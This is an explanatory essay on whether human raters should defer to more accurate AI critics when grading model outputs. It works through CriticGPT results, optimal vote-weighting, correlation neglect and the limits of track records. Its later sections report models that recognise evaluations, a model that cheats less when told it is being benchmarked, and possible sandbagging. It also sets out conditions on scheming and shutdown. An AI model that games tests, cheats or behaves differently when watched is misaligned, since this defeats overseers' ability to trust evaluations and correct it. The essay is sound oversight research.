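# When deferring to a more accurate AI critic is rational, and when it leaves human oversight without effect

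## How human evaluators came to work with AI critics

An AI critic is an AI system that judges another AI system's output and reports a verdict, a list of flaws, or both. Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, use critics to help the people who grade the models' answers. The companies then train the models on these grades, so a grading mistake can become a lasting fault in the model. On some tasks the critic is right more often than the person it helps, so following it usually gives the better grade. But a person who nearly always follows the critic may lose the ability to catch its mistakes.

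### How human judgments train a model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already write fluent text, which engineers call the policy during training. The policy writes two or more answers to the same request, and a human evaluator reads them and picks the best one. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes these comparisons as a key part of RLHF in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

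No evaluator could read all the answers that a policy writes during training. Engineers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer an evaluator would pick. The reward model gives every answer a number. In the usual version, the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

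Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices evaluators made. The next stage doesn't involve the evaluators. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. These scores are the training signal, which is what the policy uses to learn what to do more of.

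Reward models trained on human judgments also pick up the evaluators' habits. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, translated two of OpenAI's reward models into plain-language grading criteria to find out what they rewarded. The first, trained on judgments from people much like ordinary ChatGPT users, ranked relevance and concrete, usable output above accuracy and favoured a confident tone that accepted the user's premise. The second, trained on judgments from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, put more weight on getting facts right. A model trained to score well on the first could learn to confidently give users exactly what they asked for, with errors that show up only on a closer reading.

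### Why evaluators need help, and how a critic is meant to give it

Evaluators often lack the time or expertise to check an answer more closely. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that it is hard to spot every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay. A model may therefore learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people reliably miss. Even someone who writes Python well may never have used the library that an answer calls. Checking gets harder as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are subtler.

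The case for using AI critics assumes that flaws are easier to verify than to find, which *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with bugs in code. An evaluator might read four hundred lines of code and miss the one that divides by a number that can be zero, but could check that line in a minute if a critic pointed to it. But when the critic reports no flaws, the evaluator has nothing to verify and must either search the whole answer or trust the critic.

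Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of the idea on summaries of short texts. Labellers who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. In summaries that people had written to mislead, the critiques raised the share of intended flaws that labellers spotted from 27% to 45%. But people judge summaries well in about ten minutes each, and OpenAI acknowledged that a proper test needed a harder task.

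### The CriticGPT study

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 and tested on code, a harder task. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each tied to a quoted passage. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory named "/safedir". The answer checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out a real security hole: a directory with a similar name would pass the check. It also complained that the function could only read files, which hardly mattered. An evaluator who works with such a critic has to separate the important comments from the trivial ones.

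CriticGPT was trained with RLHF, after contractors had planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and they were supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the code they had altered, and could easily tell which critiques had found the bug because they knew where it was. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the critic was trained against that reward model. So the critic's skill also came from human judgment, though from people who already knew about a bug in the code.

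For comparison, McAleese and colleagues had contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data review code themselves. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' shortfall mostly to how few comments they made, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, then to the difficulty of some bugs. They thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models.

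The planted bugs also favored CriticGPT, since most of its training data was code that contractors had damaged in the same way. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and that an earlier reviewer had caught, the contractors who compared critiques preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time, a respectable margin but a much less dramatic result than the one on planted bugs. Their preferences also reflect the style and usefulness of the critiques, not only the number of bugs found.

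Of the study's results, the one for human-AI teams bears most on deference. McAleese and colleagues filled in a contractor's review form with the critic's comments and let the contractor edit it. Contractors often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often added their own. The finished reviews were no more comprehensive than the critic's alone, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of AI help for human raters, described this as a failure to push the team past the AI's own performance. That is right about the number of problems found, but it understates the value of the deletions. Making a critic more cautious reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real bugs, and the teams did better on this trade-off than any setting of the critic that McAleese and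 colleagues tried. The contractors were correcting the critic's errors, at least when it said too much.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of those cases judged that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second evaluator marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

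The 24% covers only the answers that the critic had flagged, so it does not show a fourfold gain in error-finding. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic flagged 250 out of every 1,000 answers. Reviewers would then mark down 60, the same number that a second evaluator without help would mark down after reading all 1,000. In that case, the critic would have saved three quarters of the reading but found no more errors. The reviewers who marked answers down had also just read an argument for doing so. Some may have checked the argument and others may have taken it on trust, and the 24% includes both. OpenAI conceded that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the critic has invented.

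One experiment in the study did have a known correct answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the working one without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The critic was an early version that wrote only one critique per solution, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger critic could do. But it shows that good performance on planted bugs does not always lead to better verdicts. Because of the expense, McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training a policy on critic-assisted labels improved it. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that this could fail if a critic removed some human biases from the labels and added consistent new ones.

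### Where AI graders stand in 2026

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it was beginning to build similar critics into its labelling process. AI graders have since taken on more of the work, but people still do some of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in January 2026 that Claude produces training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses, guided by a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's testing and safety, still listed hired workers who choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. At OpenAI, Sodhi and colleagues described reward models that learn from millions of human preferences alongside AI judges that follow written criteria. Jain and colleagues note that people help train AI raters and supply the judgments developers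 use to evaluate them. In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues wrote in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight "bottoms out in human judgement".

### The argument for following the critic

An evaluator with a good critic at hand has to decide what to do when the two disagree. To defer is to adopt the critic's verdict because the critic gave it, without having checked its reasons. To override is to give a final judgment that goes against it. The argument for deferring has three premises:

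1. The critic is more accurate than the evaluator.
2. Someone who wants the right answer should follow the more accurate source.
3. Accurate labels are what oversight is for.

If all three hold, the evaluator should defer, and time spent on second-guessing the critic is time wasted.

Researchers have measured whether AI raters are more accurate than human raters on some tasks. Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that searches the web and judges whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model is accurate. On 1,918 sentences it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. Such a comparison requires a third party more accurate than both, because otherwise nobody could tell directly which of the two is more accurate. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher described this arrangement as a sandwich, with ordinary raters at the bottom,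 the AI assistant in the middle and expert fact-checkers on top.

Simple probability supports the second premise, at least for an evaluator who knows nothing about the case except the two track records. The third sounds almost obvious, since labels train the policy and should be right, but it leaves out that the evaluator's judgment may also be the only check on the critic.

The figures from Jain and colleagues show that following the AI can be a rater's best choice on each sentence, even though always following it leaves the rater unable to catch its errors. A rater who adopted the AI's verdict on every sentence would be right 87.7% of the time, more than twelve points better than the average rater alone. With no other information about a sentence, the choice to follow the AI is hard to fault. But the AI is wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and this rater would get all of those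 wrong too. The final labels would match the AI's exactly, so no disagreement would lead anyone to the mistakes. If the AI became less accurate next month, the labels would get worse with it and would still match exactly.

Evaluators can move toward deference without deciding to defer. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 raters on tasks related to AI safety, some with AI help and some without. In one form of help, the AI split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it. On questions that the AI got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy was 36.2% without this help and 21.8% with it. The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who looked only at the overall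 score would have counted the help as an improvement. A defender of deference could agree, arguing that if the only purpose of oversight is to produce accurate labels, it doesn't matter that raters catch fewer of the AI's mistakes when their overall accuracy is higher.

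## When following the critic gives the most accurate answer

Arithmetic is enough to test the second premise, that someone who wants the right answer should follow the more accurate source. Suppose an evaluator has to label outputs as acceptable or flawed, and half of them are flawed. The evaluator alone labels 70% of outputs correctly, and the critic labels 90% correctly. Each is equally accurate on acceptable and flawed outputs. Their errors are independent, so the critic is wrong just as often on outputs the evaluator misjudges as on the rest.

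### Two verdicts and nothing else

Out of 1,000 outputs, the evaluator and the critic are both right about 630 (0.7 × 0.9 of the total) and both wrong about 30 (0.3 × 0.1). Because there are only two labels, they give the same label when both are wrong. They therefore agree on about 660 outputs, and their shared label is right 95.5% of the time. They disagree on the other 340, and the critic is right about 270 of these (79.4%) and the evaluator about 70.

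An evaluator who knows only the two verdicts should therefore always adopt the critic's, because when they disagree the critic is almost four times as likely to be right. The evaluator's own verdict is still useful, since a label that both judges support is much more likely to be correct than one they dispute, and a developer could send the 340 disputed labels to a specialist. But if the evaluator has to settle each label on the spot, their own verdict, which is right 70% of the time, doesn't improve accuracy.

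### How much weight each judge deserves

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best voting rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the department heads who run a firm together. In the rule they arrived at, each vote counts in proportion to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. For a judge who is right with probability $p$, the weight is

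$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the group picks the answer with the larger total. The logarithm comes in because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms does the same job as multiplying. The critic's odds are 9 to 1, which gives a weight of 2.20. The evaluator's odds are 7 to 3, which gives 0.85. Two such evaluators together (1.69) still could not outvote the critic. Three could, if all three disagreed with it, by 2.54 to 2.20. They would be right in 58.5% of those cases, and letting them overrule the critic would raise accuracy from 90% to 91%. That requires the three to make errors independently of one another as well as of the critic.

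Berend and Kontorovich (2013) give a short proof of the rule in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that the two answers are equally likely beforehand. They regard only the first assumption as truly restrictive, since anyone with data can estimate how common each answer is. The weights also depend on each judge's true accuracy, and when people have to estimate that from past cases, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For very short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cautious rule that weights each judge by estimated accuracy minus one half. Under this rule the critic would count twice as much as the evaluator, compared with 2.6 times as much under the ideal rule, and the group would lose some of the benefit of having one very good judge. How well anyone can know that a critic is right 90%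 of the time is a separate problem.

### What the evaluator's confidence adds

Nobody is equally reliable on every case. Suppose the evaluator is sure on 20% of outputs and right about 96% of those. On the other 80%, the evaluator only leans toward an answer and is right 63.5% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 70%. The evaluator's weight is 3.18 when sure and 0.55 when leaning, while the critic's is always 2.20, so the evaluator should override the critic when sure and defer otherwise.

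The table covers 10,000 outputs that the critic approved. Since the critic is right 90% of the time, 9,000 are acceptable and 1,000 are flawed.

| Evaluator's view | Actually acceptable | Actually flawed | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure it is acceptable | 1,728 | 8 | Acceptable |
| Leans towards acceptable | 4,572 | 292 | Acceptable |
| Leans towards flawed | 2,628 | 508 | Acceptable |
| Sure it is flawed | 72 | 192 | Flawed |

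Overriding the critic improves accuracy only in the last row. That row covers 264 outputs, or 2.6% of the total, and the evaluator is right about 192 of them (72.7%). Overriding the critic on these outputs raises the number of correct labels from 9,000 to 9,120, and accuracy from 90% to 91.2%. The same reasoning applies to outputs that the critic rejects, with the labels swapped.

This evaluator makes the best possible use of what they know and still corrects only 192 of the critic's 1,000 errors. In another 508 of these errors, they lean toward the right answer but defer to the critic. Deferring is more accurate overall because the same kind of leaning is wrong 2,628 times. Their final judgment matches the critic's verdict on 97.4% of outputs.

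The gain from overriding the critic also shrinks quickly as the critic improves. If the critic is right 95% of the time, the same overrides add 0.2 percentage points. Once the critic is right more than 96% of the time, the evaluator should never override it, because the critic is more reliable even in the cases where the evaluator is sure.

Even with a critic that is 90% accurate overall, the gain depends on the generous assumption that the critic does no better than usual when the evaluator is sure. People tend to be sure about easy cases, which a critic may also find easy. If the critic were right 97% of the time when the evaluator is sure, and still 90% accurate overall, the confident overrides would be right only 42.6% of the time and would lower accuracy.

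### When one kind of error costs more, or flaws are rare

So far both kinds of error have counted the same. In many settings they don't: approving code with a security hole usually does more harm than sending back code that was fine. Go back to the bare verdicts, and suppose that the critic approves an output and the evaluator objects. Out of 1,000 outputs this happens 170 times, and 35 of those outputs are flawed, which is 20.6%. Let a missed flaw cost ten times as much as a false rejection. If the chance of a flaw is $p$, then approving has an expected cost of $10p$ and blocking has an expected cost of $1-p$. Blocking is cheaper when

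$$10p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%$$

At a 20.6% chance of a flaw, the output should be blocked, although it is probably fine. If both judges approve, the chance of a flaw is 4.5% and the output should pass. The evaluator's vote, which previously had no effect, can now block an output that the critic approves.

Suppose a missed flaw counts as a loss of 10 units and a false rejection as a loss of 1. Over 1,000 outputs, following the critic misses 50 flaws and rejects 50 good outputs, for a loss of 550 units. Blocking whenever either judge objects misses only 15 flaws but rejects 185 good outputs, for a loss of 335. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but the loss falls by almost 40%. With these two judges, blocking on either objection gives a lower loss than following the critic when a missed flaw is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a false rejection.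 Above 21 times, the loss is lowest if every output is rejected, including those both judges approve.

This counts against the third premise of the argument for deference, that accurate labels are the aim, at least where the label determines what happens to the output. This doesn't mean the evaluator should record such outputs as flawed. Of the 170 outputs that the evaluator objects to and the critic approves, 135 are acceptable, so a policy trained with all of them labelled "flawed" would learn to avoid good work. The evaluator can hold an output back and still label it acceptable.

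The evaluator's vote also matters when flaws are rare, but in the opposite direction. If only one output in ten is flawed, half of the critic's flags are false alarms. When the critic flags an output and the evaluator approves it, the chance of a flaw is 30%, so "acceptable" is the more accurate label. Rejecting only the outputs that both judges reject gives 93.6% accuracy, against 90% for following the critic. The evaluator's approval should override the critic's flag whenever fewer than 20.6% of outputs are flawed. But this rule catches only 63 of every 100 flaws, where the critic alone catches 90, so it is a poor choice if missed flaws do serious harm.

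*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which two weak signals are far more informative together. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The chance that a patient has the disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags.

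### Free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

Having two opinions did not make the ideal evaluator do worse in any of these cases. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that this holds in general. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one based on less. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

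The proof compares two ways of reading a table like the one above. Let $f(j,k)$ be the expected payoff from choosing option $j$ when the new information turns out to be $k$. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

On the right, the reasoner adds up each column and commits to the better one, which gives 9,000 correct labels. On the left, the reasoner picks the better entry in every row and then adds, which gives 9,120. Choosing row by row can never give fewer correct labels than sticking to one column, and it gives more only if the best choice differs between rows. Information therefore has value only when it might change the decision. The evaluator's verdict alone could not change the label, so it did not improve accuracy, but adding an honest statement of confidence to the same verdict raised accuracy by 1.2 points.

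Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must use no resources, but evaluators spend time reading. It must not alter the thing observed. Skyrms's example is an Abbott and Costello scene in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. And the reasoner must be certain of using the new information correctly. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option anyway. Real evaluators mostly fail this last condition in a more ordinary way, by giving the critic's view the wrong weight.

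### Comparing real evaluators with the ideal

Many experiments on AI advice call a person's reliance appropriate if they follow the AI when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. The ideal evaluator accepts 80.8% of the critic's errors, so they fail this test badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition leads to contradictions. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet most of the team's mistakes are cases where the person accepted bad advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

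Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's answer and the AI's. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the final choice is the AI's answer. In the running example, the right level of reliance is 92.2%. The lower reference score comes from always following the better of the two judges, which here is the deference baseline of 90%. The upper reference score comes from making the best choice in each case, which here gives 91.2%. Any evaluator could therefore add at most 1.2 points to the baseline.

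An evaluator can rely on the critic exactly as often as they should and still reduce accuracy. If they override the critic in 7.8% of disagreements, as the ideal evaluator does, but choose the cases at random, their accuracy is 88.4%, lower than if they had always followed the critic. Guo and colleagues would attribute the whole shortfall to discrimination loss, the failure to tell which cases the AI has wrong, and none to reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall.

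Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, on questions from the American law school admission test, participants relied on the AI somewhat more than they should have, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers. The main estimate of the upper reference point treats the observed data as noise-free, which overstates what is achievable, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

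Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, find that a person working with a more accurate AI beats the AI alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more than half the time. This assumes that the person never departs from an answer on which both agree. They checked the result against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of the seven, and the pair did not beat it in any of those four.

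Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but in their own data the clinicians corrected the AI far too often. In those four studies, the clinicians kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements and were right in only 39% to 49% of those cases, so they would have been more accurate had they followed the AI. All four studies used a simulated AI, which may have made the clinicians readier to ignore it. In the three studies where the pair came out ahead, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI on their own.

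### Evidence that both judges share

The figures so far are correct only if the evaluator and the critic make errors independently. An evaluator and a critic who look at the same output and learned from the same textbooks will often be wrong about the same outputs. Suppose their accuracies are still 70% and 90%, but they are both wrong about 60 of 1,000 outputs instead of the 30 expected if their errors were independent. They then agree on 720 outputs, and the shared label is right 91.7% of the time. An evaluator who treats the critic's agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is right 95.5% of the time.

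Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It makes no difference here if both kinds of error are equally bad, because the evaluator follows the critic anyway. But if a missed flaw is fifteen times as bad as a false rejection, the evaluator should block any output with more than a 6.25% chance of a flaw. When both judges approve, the evaluator puts the chance at 4.5% and lets the output pass, although the true chance is 8.3%.

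In laboratory experiments, Enke and Zimmermann (2019, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*) found that people tend to neglect repetition when they form estimates from signals that partly repeat one another. On a scale where 0 means accounting fully for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it, the median participant scored 0.68. Higher payments lowered the median only to 0.65. In a simpler version of the task the median was 0.00, so people seem able to avoid the mistake when they can see how the signals fit together. An evaluator, however, can seldom see what a critic's verdict and their own have in common.

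Radiologists make a similar mistake in their own work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average, though contextual information about the patient did help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless these errors can be corrected, a case should usually go to a person alone or to the AI alone, not to a person with the AI's help.

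Amin and colleagues express the benefit of showing someone an AI's answer as the value its new information would have for an ideal reasoner, minus a penalty for how the person misuses it. By Good's theorem, the first term is never negative, but the penalty can be larger. In their model, the result depends on overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds. If the overlap is below one half, even a person who ignores it gains from any AI. Above one half, a weak AI makes that person less accurate, because they count the shared evidence twice and get little new evidence.

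### When distrust protects accuracy

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds trust to this model. The person multiplies the log-odds from the AI's evidence by a trust factor, then adds the log-odds from their own evidence. A trust factor of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. The AI reports how strong its evidence is, not just its verdict. If the evaluator is right 70% of the time and the critic 90%, the model implies that the critic has about six times as much evidence. If none of their evidence overlaps, ideal weighting brings the pair to 91.7%. If the evaluator already knows a tenth of the critic's evidence, the best possible result is 90.3%, and an evaluator who ignores the overlap and uses a trust factor of 1 gets 90.0%, the same as deferring.

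Trust matters more than overlap in this example. Kong and colleagues estimated the trust factor from ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's response and could revise their answers. The estimate was 0.285, so workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. In the running example, an evaluator who trusted the critic that little and neglected the overlap to the same degree as before would be right about 85% of the time, five percentage points less than someone who always deferred. Hossain and Okui (2019) offer a possible reason for the low trust in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*. In their experiments, people overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones, and the overlap in ChatBench was small, about 7% for one AI and 13% for the other.

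Discounting an AI's evidence can reduce the harm from counting shared evidence twice. Suppose an evaluator is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 67% of the time, and the evaluator already knows nine tenths of the AI's evidence. In Kong and colleagues' model, trusting the AI fully lowers the evaluator's accuracy to 69.8%, while trusting it half as much raises it to 70.1%. The benefit is small, and Kong and colleagues prove that trusting the AI less than fully never improves accuracy when the AI is at least as capable as the person. Distrusting a critic that is right 90% of the time could therefore help only on kinds of output where the critic is worse than the evaluator, and the evaluator would have to know which those are.

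The ChatBench results partly support this. Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with an AI. Those with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. These workers followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and brought accuracy to 87.7%, slightly below always deferring.

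With Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model that scored 78.7% alone, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, who reached 79.5% with the model's help. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule having only two numbers for each question, while the workers could read the AI's answer and judge whether its reasoning made sense.

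## What a critic's track record does and does not show

The argument for deference assumes that the critic is more accurate than the evaluator, 90% versus 70% in the running example. In practice, someone has to measure these accuracies by collecting outputs, finding out which are flawed, and counting how often each judge gets them right. The results depend on which outputs they collect and how they decide what counts as right.

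### Which cases, and measured against what

A critic that is more accurate than humans overall can still be less accurate on a whole class of cases. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was much more accurate than individual raters across all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. A developer who knew only the overall figures would use the AI's verdict everywhere, including on this group, about one sentence in seven, where the majority vote was more accurate.

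"Right" in that study meant matching the labels of a separate group of careful human raters, who can also make mistakes. Suppose 5% of the reference labels are wrong, and the critic is also wrong on 5% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the critic will match the labels on 90.5% of outputs and look less accurate than it is. If they are wrong about the same outputs, the critic will match every label and appear perfect. A very high score can therefore mean that the critic shares the raters' misconceptions.

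### What 300 correct verdicts establish

Suppose experts check 300 of a critic's verdicts and find no mistakes. If the critic's true error rate is $e$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-e)^{300}$. For an error rate of 1%, that is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$$

A critic with an error rate above 1% would get through 300 checks without a mistake less than one time in twenty. If a critic does so, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. When there are no mistakes, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks.

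The bound holds only for outputs that come from the same source as the 300. Suppose those were short programs that the experts could run, and the evaluator also wants the critic to judge whether designs for large systems will still be easy to maintain in five years. If one output in ten is such a design, the critic could be wrong about all of them, so its overall error rate could still be as high as about 10.9%. Another 29,700 flawless checks on short programs would lower that figure only to 10.0%.

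This gap between tested and untested cases is hard to avoid. Developers compile track records on questions that somebody can answer reliably. Evaluators can check answers themselves when checking is easy, so they most want to defer on questions they can't answer reliably.

A developer can better estimate a critic's accuracy on hard questions by testing it on questions of increasing difficulty. If the critic is right 96% of the time on questions that take an expert five minutes to settle, 95% on those that take an hour and 94% on those that take a day, it is reasonable to expect similar accuracy on questions that would take a week. It is much less reasonable to expect that accuracy on questions that no expert could ever settle, because the tests included no such questions.

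Training can also change the outputs that the critic reviews. A policy trained on the critic's approval will produce more of whatever the critic approves, including flawed work. Suppose training raises the share of outputs with a fault the critic never notices from 1% to 10%. If its other errors stay the same, the critic's error rate rises by nine percentage points even though the critic hasn't changed, and its track record from before training is out of date.

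### Rare errors that cost a great deal

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a few disastrous ones barely affect it. Suppose that ten programs out of 10,000 contain a security hole that would expose every customer's data. Critic A is wrong about 1,000 of the programs but catches all ten holes. Critic B is wrong about only 500 but misses all ten holes. B is more accurate, at 95% to A's 90%. But if an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a missed hole does 1,000, A's mistakes do 1,000 units of harm and B's do 10,490.

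Random checks would probably not reveal the difference. A sample of 300 programs has a 74% chance of containing none of the ten holes, and reviewers would then see only that B makes fewer mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a critic misses fewer than one hole in a hundred, they would need to test it on about 300 programs that have holes. At a rate of one program in a thousand, finding that many would mean searching about 300,000 programs. Developers can avoid the search by planting holes, but then the test cases again come from a different source, as CriticGPT's planted bugs did.

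### Models that recognise a test

So far the critic has behaved the same way whether or not anyone was checking it. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses the scandal to illustrate how an AI system might act as its evaluators prefer during testing and pursue something else afterwards. The system might also do badly on purpose to hide what it can do.

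Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. The study measured only how well models recognise tests when asked, so it doesn't show whether they act on that recognition.

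Models also consider, without prompting, whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

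A model may think about being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tried to distinguish awareness from its effects by examining Mythos 5.2's internal states during Anthropic's behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell from the 43% figure whether to trust the audit results more or less.

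Test results could overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Announcing a test made no significant difference to their behaviour. Correctly stating what the test measured improved results substantially, and misstating it made them substantially worse. The models seem to have been responding to what they took the task to be about.

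A small experiment on a newer model found a gap in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a chance to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's.

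Both experiments involved models acting as agents, so they don't show how much a critic's verdicts would shift. A critic is also easier to test fairly than an agent, because in both testing and use it reads an output and gives a verdict. A developer can let the critic judge real outputs and afterwards have experts check a random sample of its verdicts, so that there is no separate test for the critic to recognise. But experts can check verdicts only on outputs that people are able to evaluate. If the critic behaved differently on the others, its track record would look the same.

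A critic may also share aims or blind spots with the policy, especially if one company trained both on similar data. Its record on other models' outputs would then make it look more accurate on this policy's outputs than it is, because it would tend to miss the mistakes the policy tends to make.

### Greenblatt's conditions for safer deference

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt asks what would have to be true of AI systems before people could rely on them where checking is impossible. He uses "deference" to mean that AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions, which is far more than accepting a label. He also allows for partial deference, task by task, which is closer to the evaluator's position.

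Greenblatt's conditions concern the AIs' motives and judgment more than their scores. The AIs must not be scheming, that is, secretly working against the people in charge while appearing to cooperate. They must really try to do what people want, even on vague, open-ended work that nobody can check. Where feedback is poor, their judgment must be roughly as good as that of the best human experts. They must let people correct them or shut them down, and keep all these qualities through the equivalent of years of work.

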